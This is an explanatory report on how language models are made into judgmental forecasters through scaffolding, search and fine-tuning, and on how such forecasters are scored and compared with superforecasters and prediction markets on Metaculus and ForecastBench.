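# Scaffolding versus fine-tuning: how language models become better judgmental forecasters

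## What is judgmental forecasting, and how can a machine be made better at it?

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of future events by research and reasoning rather than by a statistical model alone. Analysts, investors and hobbyists do it when they estimate the chance of an election result, a war or a product launch. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observes that statistical methods do best where past data are abundant and conditions stay much the same. Judgment is needed where data are scarce or the situation is new. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a building will gain value next year. The company can build a decent statistical model from the prices of similar properties. But if a newspaper reports that the foundation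 of a nearby building is shifting and that building has begun to tilt, a person can easily tell which way the news will push the price, while turning the article into a variable for the model is hard.

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the article directly. They are also faster and cheaper than a panel of human forecasters, and they write out reasoning that people can inspect. Developers can improve such a model's forecasts either by building a system around it or by training it further on questions whose outcomes they know.

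### One question, from research to probability

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can submit probabilities for future events and have them scored. In 2025, 357 people submitted probabilities for its question *Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?* The question resolved Yes, meaning that the event happened as the question defined it.

Those terms matter. A proper forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, which fix in advance what will count. One question in Halawi and colleagues' dataset asks whether SpaceX's Starship will achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023, and the criteria require the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern Time on 30 April. On the Venezuela question, participants listed an aircraft carrier group in the region as a reason for a higher probability. They listed the location of a September strike,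 in international waters, as a reason for a lower one, presumably because a strike at sea would not settle the question.

A machine typically forecasts a question like this in two phases. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses the Venezuela question to illustrate how its system works in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by Jeen and Aitchison for Thinking Machines. In the research phase, search agents (copies of a model with access to search tools) look for material on topics such as the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the Venezuelan economy. The system then condenses what they find into a prompt.

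In the prediction phase, a language model reasons from that prompt to a probability. Mantic has the model describe several scenarios that could lead to the event, give each a weight, and specify when the event would be likely to occur in each. For example, with invented figures, the model might give a 75% weight to continued escalation, in which an attack has a 95% probability of coming before the end of the year, and a 25% weight to a drawn-out standoff, in which that probability is 35%. The forecast would then be 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80.

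Alur and colleagues write the prediction step as π: (q, E) → p, where π is whatever process turns a question q and evidence E into a probability p. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that this is a forecast only if the evidence was available before the date on which the forecaster commits to a probability, and that date precedes the outcome.

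### Scaffold and fine-tuning

A scaffold is everything that developers put around an unchanged model to make it forecast better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean tools, such as memory and web browsers, and the code that combines them with the model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a scaffold as "a program that handholds [the model] through a long research process". In forecasting, the term also covers prompts, repeated runs, averaging several answers and any adjustment to the final forecast.

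In the Venezuela example, the search agents, the summary they feed into the prompt and the scenario tool are all scaffold. The system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater has more. Several agents research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found, and each produces a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a statistical correction adjusts the combined forecast, but the underlying model stays the same throughout.

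Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers first set them by pre-training the model on vast quantities of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), "to optimise it for a specific application" or to make it more useful in general. Mantic trained only the model used in its prediction phase. It ran the research for about 10,000 questions beforehand, stored the resulting prompts, and then rewarded the model for putting more probability on what had happened. A model trained this way might receive the same dossier on Venezuela and weigh the carrier group differently. In the notation above, search changes E, averaging changes what is done with p, and fine-tuning changes the model inside π.

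The two methods differ in whether they change the model's weights. Scaffolding leaves the weights alone but can still draw on experience, as when developers choose a prompt because it did well on past questions or fit a correction curve to old forecasts and their outcomes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of how AI agents improve, makes the same distinction: the scaffold may change from one version to the next, while the model's parameters stay fixed. It describes such changes as fast, reversible and free of the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task damages older abilities. Developers can also use both methods at once. Halawi and colleagues did so in 2024, combining a news search, tested prompts, averaging and a fine-tuned model in one system. Because methods can be combined this way, a system's final score rarely shows which parts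 improved its forecasts.

The choice between scaffolding and fine-tuning raises the question of whether a general model already has forecasting skill that can be drawn out, or must acquire it through training. Pre-training may supply the skill, since it exposes a model to an enormous record of how wars, elections and product launches have gone, along with a lot of argument about them. But learning to continue text is different from learning to assign accurate probabilities to future events. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models of the time without search, found that most did about as well as someone who answers 50% to every question, or worse, and concluded that the models were "not naturally good at forecasting". That result fits both views, because a model without the news lacks information however skilled it is. A clear gain from fine-tuning would not settle the question either, since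 training can bring out an existing ability as well as create a new one.

If general language models already have the skill to forecast well and only need help using it, an organisation can pay for access to the best one and work on search and prompts. If the skill has to come from training, someone needs thousands of resolved questions and a model whose weights they can change.

### Scoring a probability

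A single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 80% was right or wrong, but a scoring rule can separate good forecasters from bad ones over many questions. The most common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The invented forecast of 0.8 on Venezuela scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, because the question resolved Yes. If it had resolved No, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

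Squaring may look like an arbitrary choice. Plain distance from the outcome seems more natural, but it rewards exaggeration, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Take an event with a true chance of 80%. A forecaster who honestly answers 80% will be off by 0.32 on average, while one who answers 100% will be off by only 0.20. Under the Brier score the expected result for a forecast f of an event with true probability p works out as

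(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest probability is the single best answer. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is that probability, so 50% earns 0 and certainty in the truth earns 100. Higher is better. The table uses an event with a true chance of 80%, and its baseline figures come from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

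| Stated probability | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Brier on average | Baseline if Yes | Baseline if No | Baseline on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | +48 | −74 | +24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | +85 | −232 | +21 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | +99 | −564 | −34 |

Both rules favour the honest 80%, but they penalise confident mistakes differently. A Brier score cannot be worse than 1, while a logarithmic score has no lower limit. Metaculus limits the penalty by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes −897 the worst possible baseline score on a yes-or-no question. Two systems can therefore swap ranks under a different scoring rule if one is usually sharper but occasionally badly wrong.

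The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and those of the others on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that then happens. Their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. The person who said 60% scores below zero despite having thought the event more likely than not. Because forecasters are compared on the same question, easy questions don't in themselves raise anyone's score. But a peer score means little without knowing who the peers were, since scoring +10 against professionals takes more skill than scoring +10 against weak programs.

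On a live platform, scoring also has to account for when forecasts are made. Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole period a question is open, while a "spot" score counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. Questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?" can resolve early only as Yes, so a forecaster could exploit this by starting near 100% and coming down later. To remove the incentive, Metaculus assigns a score of zero to the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

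### Calibration, discrimination and luck of the draw

An average Brier score mixes several things that matter separately here. A standard result, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation, splits it into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error and discrimination are computed by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and finding how often the events in each group happened. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and that frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged the same way. It is large when the forecaster has separated events that happen from events that do not. Siegert, writing for weather forecasters, calls these reliability and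 resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share s of the events happened, it equals s(1 − s).

Two hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 50 resolve Yes. Each forecaster gives a 60% chance of Yes to half of the questions and 40% to the other half.

| Forecaster | Events given 60% that happened | Events given 40% that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
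|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid but informed | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Calibrated but uninformed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Timid, after recalibration | 45 of 50 (now given 90%) | 5 of 50 (now given 10%) | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The timid forecaster knows a lot and understates it. Recalibration, a fixed adjustment of finished forecasts, corrects this completely. Replacing every 60% with 90% and every 40% with 10% halves the Brier score, where lower is better. Recalibration doesn't help the calibrated forecaster, whose 60% forecasts already come true 60% of the time. To improve, that forecaster would have to find out which 30 of the 50 events were going to happen, and no formula applied to the number 60% can supply that information. Siegert shows that calibration error is exactly the amount by which the Brier score improves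 when observed frequencies replace the stated probabilities, and that discrimination is the remaining advantage over someone who always gives the overall frequency.

The correction in the table is a best case because it uses the outcomes of the same questions it corrects. A working system has to fit its correction to earlier questions (Platt scaling is a common method) and rely on the bias persisting. The timid forecaster exaggerates a real tendency in language models. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%, often giving something like 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. To the extent that hedging is the problem, the forecasts already contain the necessary information, and a simple correction will make them more accurate. Better discrimination has to come from other sources, such as better evidence, better reasoning or averaging forecasts so that their separate errors cancel.

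Scores on different sets of questions should not be compared directly, because the uncertainty term varies with the share of questions that resolve Yes. Most questions of the "Will X happen before date Y?" kind resolve No. In the Metaculus tournament before the one on which Mantic tested its models, 18.8% of the equivalent questions had resolved Yes, and answering 18.8% every time in the test would have earned 22.3 baseline points, according to the Thinking Machines post. On a set with that share of Yes answers, the same strategy yields a Brier score of about 0.15 without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The familiar benchmark of 0.25 is therefore too easy to beat on many real tests.

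### The people and the tests

Most comparisons with humans use superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Another benchmark is the prediction market, such as Polymarket or Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a collective probability.

Two ongoing tests supply much of the evidence on how well machines forecast. ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the system generates others from databases, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so they can't be in a model's training data. The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a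 percentage. Always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues say the index is also strictly proper. That can't be quite right for a single question, because the square root turns the Brier score back into the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, but the distortion becomes negligible over hundreds of questions.

Metaculus tests machines on its own kind of question through a programme called FutureEval. It runs major models with the same simple prompt, usually with a news search, and ranks them by their results. This makes it possible to compare models while the scaffold stays nearly constant. FutureEval also holds tournaments in which developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, that they have designed, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions for comparison. These tournaments compare whole systems, as does the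 main ForecastBench leaderboard, which according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* admits tools, added context, fine-tuning and combinations of models. The best entries now perform at roughly the level of the best people, but their rank alone does not show whether the model, its training or its scaffold is responsible.

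## How good are machine forecasters now, and how far can the tests be trusted?

By December 2026, the best forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Eighteen months earlier they had been clearly worse. Neither Metaculus' tournaments nor ForecastBench can show which side is slightly ahead. Any comparison of scaffolding with fine-tuning has the same problem, because many of the gains developers report are small enough that a flaw in the test could have produced them.

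### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison, since its bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same weeks. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform, answered 99 of the same questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers picked the ten bots for the machine team by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot selected. They also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half.

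For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, and the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to what actually happened. A negative average means that the professionals did better. At −20, the bots typically gave about 57% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%. At −1.25 they gave 69%.

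| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The interval shows which true averages are compatible with the results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, from which the summer interval is calculated. This p-value means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The summer result is therefore a tie, but it is compatible with a true average gap of up to about six points in either direction, so it is much less precise than "−0.26" suggests.

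The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck, but the further improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be chance. The bots do worse against the professionals in individual rankings than in team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in summer four of the ten still did. The professional team also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

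The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and bots, has attracted more headlines but provides weaker evidence. In the spring 2026 Cup, as Alexander reports, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. That summer, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) identifies the winner as Mantic's system, but wrongly describes all 676 participants it beat as superforecasters. The Cup is open to anyone, and many entrants answer only a few questions. Of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, only about 54 forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, judging by the figures in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses.

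A Cup has only about fifty questions, and the rankings can change late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a leaderboard from 20 August, when a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points and Mantic was fifth with 533. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it cannot yet be used to confirm the summer result.

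### The parity dispute

ForecastBench uses far more questions than Metaculus, but it compares systems with people less directly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, whose scaffold breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for material on each and combines forecasts from several models. Its p-value was 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the accuracy is equal, since a small or noisy sample also produces high p-values. In October, Eclibra put the best systems at 68.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and the median superforecaster forecast at 68.5.

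Parity arrived slightly earlier than the institute had predicted. In October 2025 it extrapolated the trend and expected parity around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compares newer systems with a single set of forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Because the systems answered different questions, the institute must adjust for how hard each set was. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company said that about eight superforecasters answered each question, under severe time pressure. Good Judgment's own smallest projects use 16 or more, who revise their forecasts as news comes in.

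The institute had listed the ageing baseline among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that a new round with the same design would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its description of the baseline is accurate, and research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams forecast better than individuals.

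Metaculus' results address part of the complaint. Its professionals made current forecasts, discussed the questions and worked as a team, but by 2026 they no longer beat the bots by a measurable margin. In July, Good Judgment had cited the same tournaments as proof that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of the results up to Q2 2025. The frozen baseline therefore probably did not create the apparent parity, though it makes ForecastBench a poor way to tell who leads by a point or two.

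Good Judgment's objection to the questions themselves is stronger. Developers now know the templates for the dataset questions, the half of ForecastBench that comes from databases. The other half, the market questions, is meant to require judgment about one-off events, but one of the institute's own examples is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Parity on such questions is weak evidence of how well a model would forecast a novel diplomatic crisis. Metaculus' questions mostly resolve within a few months, so they don't test long-range forecasting.

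*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" on short-range questions, but the only evidence for "beat" is one Cup result and a few leads within the margin of error.

### What is a score worth when the price is in the prompt?

ForecastBench's market questions come with the current price from the prediction market or forecasting platform that supplied them. A forecaster can get a respectable score by copying that price, but such a score is almost no evidence of its own ability. The institute found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, came close to copying. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

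Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying earns. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, so zero means "as accurate as the market" and negative numbers are better. It then adds back a constant C, the market's average Brier score over all questions, and converts the result to the index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

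In August 2026, C was 0.0769. Adding this to the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gives 0.0596, which converts to a score of 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6. The same calculation gives the score for a forecaster who only copies.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
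| A copy of the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| A copy of the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Adding the market price to the prompt improved the plain models by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by just repeating the price. If an experiment gave the price to one method and not to another, it would show a large difference caused by the price rather than by either method.

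Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the hundreds of entries will look good by luck. Dominus says entrants lost to "the price they were handed", which overstates the result because the test used the price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 on the questions where both are known). Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored better than the older price, although this comparison had no significance test. The institute argues that the fresher price is the right standard because entrants have search tools and could have looked it up.

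Two forecasters come closest to beating the market. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, and the superforecasters' is −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Without the correction, both intervals lie below zero. Omitting it is defensible here because others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so Cassi's lead over the superforecasters means little. The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some mention them in their written rationales.

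Dominus also found that index scores from different dates can't be compared. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts from 2024 had not changed. The market's average error had risen by 37% as new questions resolved, which raised C for everyone.

A system can also copy market forecasts while researching a question, which makes the copying harder to notice. *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its written reasoning, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. This may be sensible for a company that wants an accurate number, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model can judge a question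 for which no market exists.

### How a backtest lets the future in

Live tests such as FutureEval take months, so developers usually use backtests to compare prompts or training runs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) divides the problems with backtests into leakage and the difficulty of extrapolating from a test to real forecasting.

Leakage through search is the most obvious kind. A developer asks a search engine for pages published before the forecast date, but the engine may list the wrong date, or the publisher may have updated an old page after the event. A single sentence, such as "the strikes, which began on Saturday", is enough to reveal the answer. Alur and colleagues found leakage in 1.65% of their search results, and at that rate a system that reads dozens of results per question may often encounter a leak. An agent that searches more persistently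 will find more leaks, so a higher backtest score may reflect better access to the answer rather than better research.

The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether something will happen before 2030. Such a question can resolve early only as Yes, so a model can get it right without knowing anything about the subject. Fine-tuning on such a collection could teach the model this pattern.

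A model may also have learned the outcome during pre-training. To get around this, some developers tell it to forecast as if it were an earlier date and ignore what came later. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. The instruction can stop a model from mentioning the outcome without removing its influence on the probability. Only questions that open after the knowledge cutoff avoid the problem, and a stated cutoff may be wrong.

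Comparisons between models of different ages can mislead. A newer model has an unfair advantage on old questions because its training data may contain the answers, and even on fresh questions an older model is at a disadvantage because its knowledge is more out of date. On the Daily Oracle benchmark, which *AI forecasting in 2026* also cites, accuracy on true-or-false questions declined by 21.5% over four years as training data aged, and giving models recent articles recovered only part of the loss. A fine-tuned model that loses to a newer general one may have lost only because its training data is older.

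### The superhuman forecaster of 2024

In 2024 Phan and colleagues presented a system called 539 as better than the human crowd on Metaculus. On 177 resolved questions it had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the crowd. That September Halawi, who had worked on the 2024 system described earlier, tested 539 on a different set of questions and informally reported that the result did not hold.

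*AI forecasting in 2026* gives several reasons to distrust the original figure. The system beat the crowd only after recalibration, a correction that nobody applied to the human forecasts. Before that, its score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. There was probably leakage too, since the researchers seem to have misjudged the model's knowledge cutoff, and Google's dates for the retrieved articles were unreliable. Even in a flawless test, a margin of 0.0018 on 177 questions would have been weak evidence.

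### How many questions are enough?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same question with probabilities a and b, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The difference between their Brier scores is

d = (a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

If a is 70% and b is 60%, d is −0.07 when the event happens and +0.13 when it does not. If the true chance is 65%, these differences average out to zero over many questions, so the forecasters are equally good. But on any one question, one of them will appear to have won by much more than 0.01. The standard deviation of d, its typical distance from the average, is about 0.095 here.

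To detect a true average difference δ, a test needs roughly

n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

questions, where σ is the standard deviation of d. The constant comes from the usual choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference: (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85. Halving the difference that one wants to detect quadruples the number of questions.

Dominus' figures give a realistic σ for forecasts that stay close to a good reference. The superforecasters' interval on 57 questions extends about 0.017 on either side, which implies a σ of about 0.065. Testing forecasters who disagree more takes more questions.

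| Typical disagreement | σ | Questions to detect 0.01 | Questions to detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, as between superforecasters and the market | 0.065 | about 330 | about 80 |
| 10 percentage points on uncertain questions | 0.10 | about 800 | about 200 |
| 20 percentage points on uncertain questions | 0.20 | about 3,100 | about 800 |

Detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 thus takes between a few hundred and a few thousand questions. Even with the smallest σ in the table, confirming the 539 system's advantage of 0.0018 would have taken about 10,000. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108 in a backtest where the superforecaster median scored 0.111, and confirming that difference would take more than 3,500 questions.

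These numbers apply only when both forecasters answer the same questions. If they answer different ones, the luck of which events happen no longer cancels out. The scores of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 80% have a standard deviation of 0.24, and comparing two such forecasters on separate sets would require about 9,000 questions each. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty to reduce this noise.

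The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and they rarely are. Ten questions about oil prices in the same week may all depend on one government decision. If a test has 1,000 questions in groups of ten, and scores within each group have a correlation of 0.3, it provides about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 270, independent questions. Metaculus gives lower weights to some related questions for this reason.

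Easy questions also make a test less informative than its size suggests. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is already within five points of 0% or 100%. Nearly every competent forecaster gives the same answer to these, so they do little to separate good methods from mediocre ones. Leaving them out would distort the results in a different way, since a system must also avoid wild errors on questions that are almost settled.

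### What makes a comparison trustworthy

A comparison of forecasting methods deserves more weight when:

- the forecasters commit to their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, or, in a backtest, the questions open after every model's knowledge cutoff and the search tools can reach only pages saved before the forecast date;
- both methods answer the same questions, on the same day, with the same access to market prices, and the results include the score for copying the price;
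- only one thing differs, so that a trained model does not also get a newer search system or an extra recalibration step;
- the developers chose their prompts, models and corrections on other questions than the ones in the final test;
- there are at least several hundred questions on varied subjects, with an interval for the difference that allows for related questions;
- any human opponents forecast at the same time and under the conditions in which they normally work.

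## How much does searching for information help?

A language model's training data ends on a fixed date, called its knowledge cutoff, and contains nothing about later events. Alur and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the price jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model whose training data ended in 2024 could not have inferred the announcement by reasoning. Developers retrain models too rarely to keep them up to date, so models need search to get recent news.

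### One-shot and agentic search

In one-shot retrieval, the developer fixes the procedure in advance. The model reads the question and writes a few search queries, a program runs them and pastes the results into the prompt, and the model gives its forecast. It has no chance to follow up on anything it reads. In agentic search, the model decides whether to search at all, reads the results, and chooses its next query in the light of them. Alur and colleagues write this as a chain in which each batch of evidence E shapes the next:

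q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p

On the Grok question, a one-shot query for the release date would probably find Musk's announcement. An agent could then check how long xAI took to release its earlier models after such announcements.

### The puzzle of the early studies

The first careful studies found that search didn't improve forecasts, though it ought to help a great deal. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models for the first ForecastBench paper. The best of them, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, only matched the public's median forecast, even when they had retrieved news articles and could see a human crowd's forecasts. Alur and colleagues point out that the most accurate entry in that study did no searching, and that adding search made the forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found no evidence of a benefit either.

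Perhaps the searches were poor, or the crowd forecasts in the prompt already reflected the news. The models may also have been too weak to use the articles. Alur and colleagues tested the first two explanations with the AIA Forecaster, the system they published at Bridgewater in November 2025.

### Bridgewater's forecaster

This is the system described earlier, in which a supervisor reconciles the forecasts of independent agents. It runs ten copies of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on each question. The agents search through a commercial provider and Bridgewater's own collection of news. When they disagree, the supervisor often looks up a base rate, meaning how frequently events of that kind happen, or checks an agent's factual claim. It then proposes a revised forecast and rates its confidence in the revision. The revision replaces the average of the ten forecasts only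 if that confidence is high. Finally, the system recalibrates the forecast with Platt scaling.

Alur and colleagues tested the whole system on 498 ForecastBench questions and on a harder set from a prediction market. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Prediction market set |
|---|---|---|
| General public, median | 0.1451 | – |
| Best earlier AI entry on ForecastBench | 0.133 | – |
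| o3 on its own | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.1110 | – |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Market price | – | 0.1106 |

On ForecastBench, the system's lead over plain o3 is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0025), but its lead over the superforecasters could easily be luck (p = 0.15).

The harder set covers politics, economics and technology, and leaves out markets with little trading. The market price scored 0.015 better than the system on this set (p = 0.057). The p-value is less reliable than it looks, because the 1,610 forecasts are far from independent: they come from only 322 markets, each forecast on five dates. The system's research did add information that the price lacked, since a blend with about two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the system scored 0.106, better than either alone.

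### With search and without

To measure the effect of search alone, Alur and colleagues turned off the supervisor and the recalibration and varied only how the agents got their information. They compared two unnamed commercial search providers. Provider A answers questions asked in ordinary language, while provider B is built for AI agents and returns web pages.

| Search method | Brier score on ForecastBench |
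|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Provider B, one-shot | 0.1217 |
| Provider B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Provider A, one-shot | 0.1174 |
| Provider A, agentic | 0.1140 |

The best search improved the score by 0.0090, or about 7%. The supervisor and recalibration together then improved it from 0.1140 to the final 0.1076, so search contributed somewhat more than half of the total improvement over the version without search.

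The worst search, one-shot retrieval of the kind that earlier studies used, improved the score by only 0.0013. This small gain supports the first explanation of the puzzle. Alur and colleagues suspect that provider B did worse because a typical web page contains little that is relevant to the question.

Agentic search beat one-shot search by about 0.0034 with both providers, and provider A beat provider B by about 0.0042 with both methods. This consistency is somewhat reassuring, but all five rows use the same questions, and the table gives no confidence intervals. By the formula given earlier, confirming a difference of 0.0034 would take about 2,900 questions even if the forecasts rarely disagreed by much. Confirming the full 0.0090 would take between 400 and 1,000. The best version also had access to Bridgewater's own news collection, which may account for part of its advantage. The evidence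 that good search helps is fairly strong, but it is only suggestive that agentic search beats one-shot search.

Berman's *One Shot Is Not Enough* offers some further support. With iterative search, the share of questions on which a supervisor had to settle a large disagreement between forecasts fell from 21% to 6%, according to Metaculus (2026). This doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate, but it suggests that one-shot searches often leave each run with different, incomplete information.

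### A price is a summary of the news

The second explanation was that the crowd forecasts in the prompt already reflected the information a search would find. Alur and colleagues tested this on the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. They ran the system with and without search, and with and without the current price, and blocked the largest prediction market sites so the agents could not look up the price.

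| | No price in the prompt | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Repeating the price without any model scored 0.096.

Traders read the news and bet on it, so a market price summarizes a lot of reporting in one number. Giving the model that number improved its score by 0.013, about 42% of the 0.031 improvement from search. The models in the first ForecastBench study were given such prices on market questions, so they already had much of the information that a mediocre search could have found. The best overall entry in that study scored 0.109 on these questions, which is worse than it would have scored by repeating the market price.

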